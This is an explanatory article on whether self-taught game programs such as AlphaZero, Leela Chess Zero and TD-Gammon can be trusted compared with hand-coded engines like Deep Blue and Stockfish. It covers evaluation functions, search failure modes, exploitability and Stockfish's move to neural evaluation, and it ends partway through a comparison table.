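# Can a self-taught game player be trusted? Learning from scratch versus hand-coded strategy

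## Two ways to build a game player, and what it means to trust one

Strong programs for games such as chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) usually combine an evaluation, which estimates how good a position is, with a search, which looks ahead through possible moves and applies the evaluation to the positions it reaches. For decades, people wrote the evaluation for chess programs by hand. They listed the things that matter in a position, such as an extra piece or an exposed king, and gave each a weight. Deep Blue, which beat the human world chess champion in 1997, worked this way, and so did the 2016 version of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, instead evaluates positions with a neural network, a very large formula whose numbers come from training on games against copies of itself.

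Training of that kind is called self-play. Learning from scratch means learning from the rules and self-play alone, with no human games and no hand-written strategy. Silver and Hassabis (2017) argue for this approach in *AlphaGo Zero*, a post on AlphaZero's predecessor, because human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable for some problems. The objection is that a self-taught player is hard to trust. Nobody wrote its strategy down, so nobody can look it up, and a program that was never given the abstract ideas people use may lack them and fail where they matter. Which kind of player is more robust, and which can people understand? Can anyone tell in advance where a self-taught player will fail? The assumption behind the objection, that such players have no high-level ideas, also needs testing.

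### One position, two evaluations

Take a chess endgame in which White has a king, a rook and three pawns against Black's king, bishop and four pawns. One white pawn is passed, meaning that no black pawn can block or capture it on its way to promotion. White's king is slightly more exposed than Black's. A hand-coded evaluation counts each feature as White's total minus Black's, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. With invented weights in units of one pawn:

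(+1 rook × 5) + (−1 bishop × 3) + (−1 pawn × 1) + (+1 passed pawn × 0.5) + (−1 king shelter × 0.3) = +1.2

When a hand-coded engine scores White as ahead by a little more than a pawn, anyone who doubts the score can see which term to dispute. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the first AlphaZero paper, give the general form of this score as v(s, w) = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) lists the features of position s and w lists their weights. The features of the 2016 Stockfish included material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. Manual and automatic tuning both set the weights, so even this design did not rely purely on human judgement. The weighted sum is reliable only in quiet positions, so the engine plays out pending captures and checks before applying it. An alpha-beta search then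 looks for the line that is best for each side in turn, skipping branches that cannot change the result.

AlphaZero's network takes the same endgame as a stack of 8 × 8 grids, which mark where each piece is now and where it was over the preceding moves, plus a few facts such as castling rights. It returns a policy p and a value v, written (p, v) = f_θ(s). The policy gives a probability to every legal move. Here it might give 0.62 to a rook move, 0.21 to pushing the passed pawn, and the rest to the other moves. The value estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), here perhaps +0.4. In AlphaZero, both are outputs of one network, although people often speak of a policy network and a value network.

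The symbol θ stands for all the numbers inside the network, and no single one of them is the weight of a passed pawn. AlphaZero's design comes from AlphaGo Zero, whose smaller version had 38 layers of 256 × 256 × 9 weights each, or about 22 million numbers (calculated from the published design). The network may well represent passed pawns somehow, but a researcher has to run experiments to find out, whereas anyone can check whether the hand-coded formula includes them by reading it.

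### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero starts with random numbers in its network and plays no better than chance. The cycle that improves it runs as follows.

1. The network guides a search. At each turn the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a form of look-ahead that spends its effort on moves the network rates highly and has not yet explored much. In training AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, and each simulation walks down the tree of possible continuations to a new position and has the network evaluate it once.
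2. The search produces a better choice of move. It counts how often it tried each move from the current position and turns the counts into probabilities π. The program draws its move from π.
3. The result labels every position. When the game ends, the rules give an outcome z of −1, 0 or +1, and every position in the game receives that outcome as its label, seen from the side of the player to move.
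4. Training fits the network to both. It adjusts θ so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

The quantity that training minimises is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises a policy that differs from the search's move choices, and the third keeps the network's weights small so that the network does not merely memorise. In chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games in about nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors.

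The loop works because search adds strength that the network can then learn. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its highest-probability move without search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search. (Elo measures playing strength, and a 200-point gap means the stronger side wins about 75% of the time.) Anyone asking what AlphaZero "knows" therefore has to specify whether they mean the network alone or the network with search.

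The label z records who won a game between two copies of the current program, which can differ from who should have won. If White blunders in a winning position at move 60 and loses, White's good position at move 10 still enters the training data as a loss. Such errors average out over many games if the mistakes are scattered, but not if both copies share the same flaw, since neither will exploit it.

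Training also covers only a tiny fraction of the game. The program's 21 million training games of Go, even at 700 moves each, contain on the order of 10^10 positions, and Go has roughly 10^172. Almost every position that an opponent can reach is new, so the program's play depends on how the network generalizes from what it learned. The learning procedure works for different games, but what a network learns applies only to the game it was trained on. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook chapter *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

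### How a confident error starves the right move

At every step down the tree, the search picks the move a with the highest sum Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average value of the positions the search has so far reached through that move, and it starts at 0 for a move with no visits. U is an exploration bonus:

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to a)

P is the prior, the probability that the policy gave the move before any search, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A move with a high prior gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the search visits that move more often. The bonus for a rarely visited move grows slowly, because the total in the numerator keeps growing. At the end of the search, the program plays the most visited move.

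Suppose there are two legal moves and c = 1. The wrong one leads to positions that average +0.2. The right one is a sacrifice that wins by force, but the network's first evaluation after it is −0.5, because the program has just given up a piece and the point comes several moves later. The number of visits before the search turns to the right move depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior on the right move | Prior on the wrong move | Total visits before its first visit | Total visits before its second visit |
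|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 6 | about 65 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 46 | about 860 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 581 | about 20,000 |

With a prior of 0.01 and 800 simulations, the search tries the right move once, gives it a low value because it loses a piece, and never tries it again. Training makes this worse because it moves the network's priors p towards the search's visit shares π. The right move's share is 1 in 800, or 0.00125, so the next network will tend to give it a prior below 0.01.

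AlphaGo Zero's self-play partly guards against this by mixing random noise into the priors at the root of the search, using one quarter noise and three quarters policy. A high random draw of 0.2 would raise the right move's prior from 0.01 to 0.0575, enough for the search to try it early. But the noise applies only to the move about to be played, so it would not raise the prior of a neglected move three turns later. The invented case also needs two errors at once, a low prior and a misleading first evaluation. If the network had returned +0.9 after the sacrifice, the search would have switched to it immediately.

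In real positions, search sometimes corrects the policy network's misjudgment and sometimes fails to. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. In a position with a forced checkmate in two moves, its policy network gave a knight move a prior probability of 61% and the correct queen sacrifice 16%, but the search found the mate after 15 visits. In another position, with a forced mate in five, the correct first move had a similar prior of 16.5%, but the search had not found the mate after more than a million visits. Zhou and Riis attribute this failure to poor guidance from the policy network. However, a move with that prior should get its first visit within about ten simulations, so the search probably failed because of how the network rated moves and positions deeper in the tree.

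They add that an ordinary alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly. Alpha-beta passes the single best line up to the root, along with the largest evaluation error. MCTS averages over many positions, so scattered errors tend to cancel, and Silver and colleagues suggest this is why it suits a neural network. But averaging can also hide one decisive line until the search has visited it often.

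### Four meanings of trust

To call a player trustworthy can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

Average strength is how well a player does against the opponents it normally meets. Elo ratings and matches measure it. For example, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish.

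Worst-case robustness is how well a player does when somebody picks the opponent or the position to hurt it. Self-play does not guarantee this, although there is a respectable argument that it should provide it. A self-taught player always faces an opponent as strong as itself, so training should fix any weakness that is easy to find. Mathematicians have also proved that idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by deviating alone. But the proofs do not cover the approximate versions that people run on computers, and self-play can cycle between strategies in games like rock-paper-scissors, where no strategy beats all others. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested the argument on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and beat it in more than 97% of games with an opponent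 that loses to amateurs.

Readability is whether a person can follow why the player chose a move, or what its strategy is in general. In *Domain-Level Explainability*, a position paper on using game-playing methods in industry, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) treat robustness and explainability as separate reasons to trust a system. They say people may come to trust a system that has only one of these, and will trust it more if it has both. They also note that even human-readable rules become hard to follow when there are many. This matters for hand-coded engines, which choose moves by searching millions of positions with many special-case shortcuts, even though each term of the evaluation is easy to understand.

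The ability to predict failures is the most demanding of the four. It requires specifying the kind of position and the kind of error before anyone has seen the error happen. Readability may not be enough for this. Andrulis and colleagues discuss a review which concludes that understandable explanations let people predict what a model will do, but they object that this assumes the person already knows the right action. When the program is stronger than the person, the person may understand an explanation perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the move is brilliant or a blunder.

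People can also predict how a player will behave without examining its network. Neural networks are known to have difficulty with parity (whether a count is odd or even). Zhou and Riis argued from this that an AlphaZero-style player would struggle with Nim, a simple game of taking counters from heaps. They then trained one and found that it did.

### Measuring the worst case

Game theorists have a precise measure of worst-case robustness, called exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Let u₁(σ₁, σ₂) be the average payoff to player 1 when the players use strategies σ₁ and σ₂, and let v* be the payoff that player 1 gets when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of σ₁ is

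e(σ₁) = v* − min over all σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

A player's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to perfect play, against the opponent best suited to beating it. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of perfect play, v*, is 0. A player who always picks rock loses every round to paper and has an exploitability of 1. One who picks rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each loses 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round to an opponent who always picks paper. A player who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. *ApproxED* (2023), a method for finding equilibria in games with continuous choices, applies the same idea to a whole set of strategies, scoring them by how much the players could gain if each changed strategy alone.

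Exploitability is a harsh measure in chess and Go. These games have no dice or hidden cards, so an opponent who knows one line that beats a program can repeat it. Suppose that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, and that a program always answers the same position with the same move. If an opponent can steer the program into even one losing line, its exploitability is 1, the same as that of a program that loses every game. The measure doesn't reflect how rare the losing line is or how hard it was to find, which is why Wang and colleagues also report how much computing their attack needed.

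Nobody can calculate a player's exact exploitability in a large game, because that would require going through the entire game tree. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaces the perfect opponent with an adversarial policy, an opponent trained by search and reinforcement learning to beat one particular player. The paper's adversarial policy learned to exploit an AlphaZero agent. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of games when the agent played without search and 65% when the agent used 800 search visits per move. If the attacker takes each colour equally often, the fair result is 0, and a 65% win rate gives an average payoff of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The agent's exploitability is then at least 0.30. A better attacker might exist, so the true figure could be much higher, and a failed attack is only weak evidence of safety.

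### Champions and experts

Exploitability counts only the errors that an opponent can bring about from the normal starting position, and a player may have any number of others. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a champion, which gets the best achievable result against any opponent from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can legally arise.

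Their illustration is a fighter who can always force the fight into either open savanna or dense jungle. The fighter is superb in the savanna and useless in the jungle, so it always chooses the savanna and never loses. It is a champion but not an expert, and an observer who saw only its results could not tell that it lacked expertise.

By the previous formula, a champion has zero exploitability from the starting position. The difference between a champion and an expert matters in two situations. The first is when the opponent can influence which positions arise, as in chess and Go. Zhou and Riis think it plausible, but do not prove, that in some games a player must be an expert to be a champion, because the stronger side cannot keep the game in familiar positions. The second is when people use the program for something other than playing whole games. For example, an analyst might give it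 a composed chess problem with a position unlike those it knows. AlphaZero-style training aims at winning from the start of the game, so failures on such positions are not very surprising.

Claims of champion status usually rest on less evidence than the definition requires. Zhou and Riis themselves measure the champion status of their Nim players by Elo rating against earlier versions of the same program, which shows that a player beats its predecessors. Expert status is easier to check where there is an oracle, meaning a solver or formula that gives the provably correct move in any position.

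### What would show that a player has an abstraction

An abstraction here means an internal representation of a general idea that the player applies correctly in every case the idea covers, familiar or not. One example is the ladder in Go, a zigzag chase in which one side keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, sometimes right across the board. Whether it succeeds depends on what stands in its path far away. Human beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, but Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero handled them properly only much later in its training, after it had picked up many ideas that people find harder.

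That report is based on watching the program play. It shows that the moves came to fit the human concept, but not what inside the program produced them. Three further findings would each add to this evidence.

The concept can be read from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a position. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple model trained to predict from the activations alone whether, for example, a ladder works. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not have learned it from play. KataGo's designers give their network a map of the stones that a ladder can capture, so a probe would find information about ladders that people had supplied. A fair test compares the probe with one trained on only the input, or on the activations of an untrained network.

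A network can carry information that its output doesn't depend on. To test whether a concept affects the moves, a researcher has to alter the activations so that they represent a working ladder where there is none, then see whether the policy and value change as a working ladder would justify. If nothing changes, the probe has found information that the network doesn't use to choose its moves.

Another possible finding is that the concept holds in unfamiliar cases. A network might read ladders correctly, and play by them, in the shapes that turn up in self-play, but fail when a ladder is longer than usual or runs past an odd arrangement of stones. It would then have learned a set of patterns that only overlaps with the concept. Of the three findings, this one bears most directly on where a player will fail, and the other two can't replace it because both can be positive on ordinary positions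 alone. It is also the easiest to misjudge when the program passes. A tree search with enough visits can solve a ladder by playing it out move by move, without a general concept of ladders, so the test has to examine the network with the search switched off.

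## Deep Blue and Stockfish: strategy written by hand

In a hand-coded engine, a programmer has written an explicit test for passed pawns, so no probe is needed to find out whether the engine has the concept. Because the definition is exact, the test gives the right answer in every legal position, familiar or not, and the engine has this abstraction in the strict sense. King safety has no exact definition, so programmers count features that usually accompany an unsafe king, such as missing pawns in front of it or enemy pieces aimed at the squares around it. Anyone can read the count, but it only approximates king safety.

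### Scoring a position

The weights in a hand-coded evaluation usually change during the game. An exposed king is dangerous while the queens are on the board and matters much less once they are gone, whereas a passed pawn becomes more valuable as the pieces that could stop it disappear. Many engines therefore give each feature two weights and calculate two sums, M for the middlegame and E for the endgame. They blend the two:

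score = p · M + (1 − p) · E

The number p is 1 when all the pieces are on the board and 0 when only kings and pawns remain. A common way to calculate it is to count 1 for each knight or bishop, 2 for each rook and 4 for each queen, and divide by 24, the total at the start of the game.

Suppose White has sacrificed a pawn to break open the position of Black's king, and all the pieces are still on the board. White also has an isolated pawn, one with no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file, and Black has a passed pawn. With invented weights, in units of one pawn:

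| Feature | Count, White minus Black | Middlegame weight | Endgame weight | Adds to M | Adds to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawns | −1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Pawns missing in front of the enemy king | +2 | 0.7 | 0 | +1.4 | 0 |
| Isolated pawns | +1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Passed pawns | −1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Total | | | | +0.3 | −2.1 |

With all the pieces on the board, White is slightly ahead at +0.3. If the players exchange queens and nothing else changes, p falls to 16/24, and the score becomes ⅔ × 0.3 + ⅓ × (−2.1) = −0.5. White falls behind because its compensation for the pawn was the exposed black king, a feature whose endgame value in the table is zero.

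Real evaluations don't always give each feature a fixed value. In the last hand-coded versions of Stockfish, the main king-danger term grew with the square of the danger count, so an extra attacker added a larger penalty when others were already there. People could still follow the calculation. The Chessprogramming wiki describes an online guide to Stockfish's evaluation that let readers enter any position and go through the tree of terms and sub-terms behind its score.

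### Looking ahead with alpha-beta

Alpha-beta search decides which positions need a score. Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B, and the search has found that A leads to +0.3 against Black's best reply. If the first reply it examines to B holds White to −0.5 or less, B is worse than A, and the search can skip Black's other replies. With 35 legal moves per turn, a full search six half-moves deep has to score about 1.8 billion final positions, while alpha-beta has to score about 86,000 if it always tries the best moves first. Both searches give the same answer, so any mistake has to come from the evaluation or from stopping too early. Practical engines also use riskier shortcuts, such as spending less effort on moves that look poor, and these can cause additional mistakes.

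Search makes an engine's choice of move much harder to understand than its evaluation of a position. The score displayed for a move is the evaluation of a position many moves later. A person can check the sum that produced that score, but whether best play leads to that position depends on all the alternatives the search rejected.

### Deep Blue's 8,000 features

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue at IBM, describe a machine that took both parts of this design to an extreme. Its evaluation had about 8,000 features, which ranged from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns of rooks and pawns. Some features had fixed values throughout a search, while the values of others, including those for king safety and passed pawns, changed with the material left on the board, much as in the blended score above. The evaluation ran on 480 specialised chess chips,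 and the system examined an average of 126 million positions per second during the 1997 match. At that rate, it could examine more than 22 billion positions in three minutes, roughly the average time for a move.

The designers set most of the values by hand. According to Campbell and colleagues, an automated comparison of the program's preferences with expert moves showed that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low, and the team raised them before the rematch. A database of grandmaster games also steered Deep Blue towards moves that strong humans had played in the same opening positions.

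The emphasis on speed went back at least to 1980, when a fast-searching machine called Belle won the world computer chess championship in a playoff against a program that tried to choose promising moves more as a human would. Many programmers concluded that deeper search could make up for missing knowledge.

### The odd move in game 1

On May 3, 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov was winning the first game of his rematch with Deep Blue when the computer played a rook to d1 on move 44. This did nothing to hold back Kasparov's advanced pawns, and the game ended one move later. According to the popular story, a bug produced the rook move, and Kasparov, unable to explain it, took it for deep planning.

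The evidence for the bug is good. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, described it in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, ten years before the story became widely known. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a chess forum post by BB+, quotes the passage. In Hsu's account, the program had selected a rook move to f5, which would have prolonged the game, but a bug made it play the other move instead. The same bug had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training match. Murray Campbell, another designer, told the statistician Nate Silver about the bug for a book published in 2012. As Finley reports the interview, Campbell said that the machine could not select a move and picked one at random. The two designers agree that there was a bug, but their accounts differ on whether the program had first settled on a good move.

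Later retellings often place the bug in the wrong game. In game 2, Deep Blue declined to win material and played a quiet defensive move, which led Kasparov to suspect human help. TIME suggests that the bug may have caused this move, and Finley's report also connects the two. Hsu's account is more reliable because Hsu names the game, the move and the intended alternative. Kasparov's remark that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), is also about refusing a short-term advantage, which fits game 2 but not the rook move.

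The evidence that Kasparov saw the rook move as a sign of deep planning is weaker. Boyd (2015) attributes this claim to Silver and adds that nobody will fully know how the move affected Kasparov's play. ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* repeats Silver's claim and leaves readers to judge it from a grandmaster's analysis of the game. UALR Public Radio (2014) uses Campbell's account in Silver's book to explain why Kasparov resigned game 2, which his fans found overnight he could have drawn. Silver argues that the rook move shook Kasparov's confidence, which would help explain the resignation, but there are other possible explanations.

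Kasparov could see only the moves, not the code, and a hand-coded player's moves are no easier to interpret than anyone else's. Having the code helped the designers fix the bug that same night. But they had already lived with it for more than a month, and it had nothing to do with the 8,000 features or their weights. Being able to read a strategy doesn't rule out errors in the system that carries it out. In February, a fault involving a new chip had given the program an extra queen that was not on the board, and the team needed two weeks to correct it.

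Kasparov had correctly predicted Deep Blue's weaknesses once before, without reading any code. After losing the first game of their 1996 match, he studied how the program played, then won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997).

### Failures that follow from the design

Some weaknesses of hand-coded engines follow from the way they work. One is the horizon effect, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner named in 1973. A search has to stop at some depth, and an engine may prefer a line that pushes a loss just past that depth, even if the line only delays the loss.

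Suppose an engine looks six half-moves ahead, and its opponent needs two quiet moves to trap a bishop and a third to take it. The capture is the sixth half-move, so the engine scores its position at −3. If the engine can sacrifice a pawn in a way that forces an immediate reply, the bishop's capture is delayed to the eighth half-move, outside the search. The score is then only −1, so the engine gives up the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is still in danger, so it may sacrifice another pawn, and it can end up losing two pawns as well as the bishop.

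Anyone who understands the search can predict that the horizon effect will occur in some positions, but predicting which ones is much harder because real engines search some lines deeper than others. They play out pending captures and look further along forcing lines, and Deep Blue's designers especially emphasized such extensions. These measures make the horizon effect rarer, but they also make the search depth so irregular that the practical way to find out whether an engine will go wrong in a position is to run it.

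Another weakness is the fortress, a position that the side with less material can hold because the other side cannot break in. For example, suppose White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king, which stands in the corner where the pawn would promote. If the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to that corner, White can never drive the king out, and the game is a draw. The pawn is both passed and isolated, so with 3 points for the bishop and the endgame weights from the table above, the evaluation is still 3 + 1.2 + 0.7 − 0.2 = +4.7. Search does not easily correct the error, because White can shuffle pieces without losing anything and the 50-move rule allows a draw only after 100 half-moves without a capture or pawn move.

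This failure is visible in the code, because the evaluation adds up material and has no term for whether the stronger side can make progress. Programmers could therefore write a special rule for the edge pawn and the wrong bishop. Engines can also look up the exact result of such endings in tablebases, which are databases of solved positions. But even the tables for seven pieces take about 17 terabytes, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. Tablebases don't cover most fortresses with more than seven pieces, and nobody has a complete list of them.

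The third weakness is that the programmers left some ideas out. If two positions have identical feature counts, a weighted sum gives them the same score, whatever the weights are. For example, suppose a white bishop captures a pawn on a7, and Black then blocks its way out by advancing a pawn to b6. An evaluation that counts every bishop as 3 points scores White as a pawn ahead, even though the bishop may be lost. A person can predict this error just by noticing that the feature list doesn't include trapped pieces.

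However, a wrong score does not necessarily lead to a wrong move. If the engine searches far enough ahead to find the capture of the bishop, it will not take the pawn. People can therefore learn by reading the evaluation which kinds of position the engine scores wrongly, but not whether it will make a mistake in a particular game.

### How a neural network replaced Stockfish's evaluation

Stockfish's developers tested and tuned their hand-coded evaluation on Fishtest, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. Fishtest is a network of volunteers' computers that plays very large numbers of games between versions of the engine. One tuning method changes many weights slightly at random, plays games between the resulting versions, and moves the weights towards those of the winner. The engine thus learns from games against near-copies of itself, although people still choose the features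 and the form of the calculation. Games influenced the numbers in both Stockfish and AlphaZero, but people chose the features only for Stockfish, so the difference between the two was one of degree.

On August 6, 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network that could score positions in place of the handwritten evaluation. The network, called NNUE (short for "efficiently updatable neural network"), came from computer shogi. It takes basic facts about where the pieces stand and returns a score. The rest of the engine, including the alpha-beta search, stayed largely the same.

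An ordinary network would be too slow for a search that evaluates millions of positions per second. NNUE is faster because most moves change only a few of its inputs. In the first version Stockfish used, each input stood for a combination such as "own king on g1, enemy knight on e5". There were about 41,000 combinations for each side, and at most 30 applied at once. Each combination had 256 weights, which were added to running totals when it applied. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the weights for its old square and adds those for its new one, without recalculating the rest. A few small layers then turn the totals into a score. The first layer alone had about 10.5 million weights, compared with Deep Blue's 8,000 features.

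The developers measured the gain before they adopted the network. In 60,000 fast games against the hand-coded version, the new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which corresponds to a gain of about 93 Elo. A second test, with 40,000 longer games on more processor threads, showed a gain of about 89 Elo. Stockfish with NNUE typically searches about half as many positions per second, but its better scoring of positions more than made up for the slower search.

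Stockfish's first neural networks were trained on millions of positions that Stockfish had scored by searching to a moderate depth with its hand-coded evaluation, so they did not learn chess from scratch. They learned to estimate in one step the score that a search several moves deep would produce with the old evaluation. Much of the human knowledge in that evaluation probably passed into the networks this way, in a form that nobody could read term by term.

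Within a year, Stockfish was using a network trained on data from a self-taught player, Leela Chess Zero. *The importance of open data* (Leela Chess Zero, 2021) announced the change on June 14, 2021. The idea began as the Leela project's plan for an April Fools' joke. For version 14, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions that Leela had evaluated with billions that Stockfish had evaluated. The engine now used judgements from self-play but still searched in the traditional way.

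The hand-coded evaluation lost its role in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 6, 2020 | The developers add NNUE, and a further change the same day limits it to positions with fairly balanced material |
| September 2, 2020 | Stockfish 12 is the first release with NNUE |
| July 2, 2021 | Stockfish 14 uses a network trained partly on Leela's evaluations |
| July 2023 | The developers delete the hand-coded evaluation from the development version |
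| February 24, 2024 | Stockfish 16.1 is the first release without it |

NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) reproduces the developer's explanation that Stockfish kept its old evaluation alongside the network because the old one was faster. The engine could use it for lopsided positions and save the network for close ones. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports a gain of 130 Elo points over version 11, which came from other improvements as well as the network.

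By 2023 the old evaluation made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code but contributed only about 2 Elo, according to the developers' note in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*. In three tests of 100,000 games each, Stockfish lost between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo without it. The developers had kept it partly because they hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but they wrote that this had not happened.

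### What the change cost and what it gained

According to the Stockfish project's documentation, the old evaluation is about 250 Elo weaker than the current network, a gap at which the stronger side would score about 81%. Only part of Stockfish's progress came from the network. The Stockfish team estimated in 2021 that version 14 was at least 400 Elo stronger than a leading engine of 2016, and the first NNUE tests account for only about 90 of those points. Improvements to the search also made Stockfish stronger with the old evaluation. In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one user estimated from an informal test that version 16 without its network was 30 to 40 Elo stronger in fast games than the last version before NNUE.

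In exchange, people could no longer take a score apart and change the weight of a term they disagreed with. A user of the current engine can remove a piece from the board and see how the score changes, but this shows only how much the piece affects the network's score, not why. Another user in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* called NNUE a "blackbox" that provided strength at the expense of style. Stockfish's moves lost less transparency than its scores, since they already depended on a search that nobody could follow in full.

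The new evaluation did not remove every old weakness either. The Stockfish team reported that version 18, released in 2026, was significantly better at detecting stalemates and evaluating fortresses. The team credited this partly to a method that corrects the network's scores using what the search has found. Earlier versions with a fully neural evaluation had therefore still misjudged fortresses, so the hand-written formula cannot have been the only cause.

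Human chess ideas have also returned to the engine. Version 18 gave the network extra inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, which the old evaluation had covered with its own terms. Version 19, also from 2026, dropped the redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns, and the Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18. A Leela network scored all of version 19's hundreds of billions of training positions. People once again choose some of the features, but training sets how much each one counts, and most of that training now relies on scores from a self-taught player.

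## AlphaZero and the argument over built-in knowledge

Self-taught game programs existed long before AlphaZero. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, wrote TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. He trained it both with and without hand-made features, so his results are an early test of how much human knowledge helps.

### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around the board, and a player who lands on an opponent's lone checker sends it back. Each turn has 21 possible rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so deep search is impractical. TD-Gammon therefore relied on its evaluation, scoring the position after every legal move and playing the move with the best score.

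Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a training method that moves each estimate towards the next one. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance of winning, and one move later gives White 45%. Training lowers the first estimate, and it also lowers the estimates for earlier positions by smaller amounts. The rule for changing the network's weights w is

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t

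Y(t) is the estimate at step t, and ∇Y(k) is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for position k. The constant α sets the size of each change, and λ sets how quickly the correction fades for earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. When λ = 1, the corrections don't fade, and together they move each estimate toward the final result, as AlphaZero's value training does.

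In the first experiments, the network's only input was the number of checkers at each location. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units (the intermediate numbers it calculates) played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's previous program. Neurogammon had learned from expert games, used hand-made features that represented expert concepts, and won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. In an earlier paper, Tesauro reports that the self-taught network also beat comparable networks trained on a very large set of expert data.

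Tesauro then gave the self-taught network Neurogammon's features, and it became far stronger than any earlier backgammon program. Every numbered version of TD-Gammon had these features:

| Version | Games against top human players | Net result in points | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

The features can't explain the progress from version 1.0 to 2.1. Version 2.0 had much more training and a short search, and with so few games, dice luck also affects the totals. The fairest reading is that training on self-play worked better than training on human games, but human-designed features still helped the self-taught network.

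TD-Gammon's estimates of positions were less reliable than its moves. Tesauro found that the estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, although choosing between good moves often requires much finer distinctions. The program still chose well because the positions it compared were very similar, so its errors were about the same for each and cancelled out. Strong moves are therefore weak evidence that a player's forecast of the result is right.

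Backgammon may also suit self-play unusually well. The dice force the program into varied positions and make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair trained a competitive player without Tesauro's learning rule. They started with a network whose weights were all zero and improved it by simple trial and error. This suggests that the game itself accounts for some of Tesauro's success. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver wrote of a "lingering disappointment" that nobody had repeated that success in Othello, Go or chess, although Tesauro had mentioned good early results in Othello.

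### What DeepMind removed and what it kept

The first version of AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, still learned from people. Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy to imitate about 30 million human moves. That policy won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program. After more than a million games of self-play, it won 85%.

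In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. According to DeepMind (2017), after 40 days of training it also overtook AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's best players. Master is the more informative comparison because it used the same kind of network, learning method and search, but started from human games and had hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero won their match 89–11. Their training runs were not identical, but the result shows that human knowledge wasn't necessary for the strongest play.

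The three programs differed as follows:

| Ingredient | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-made strategic features | Yes | No | No |
| Go's rotations and reflections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rules of the game | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board laid out as a grid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

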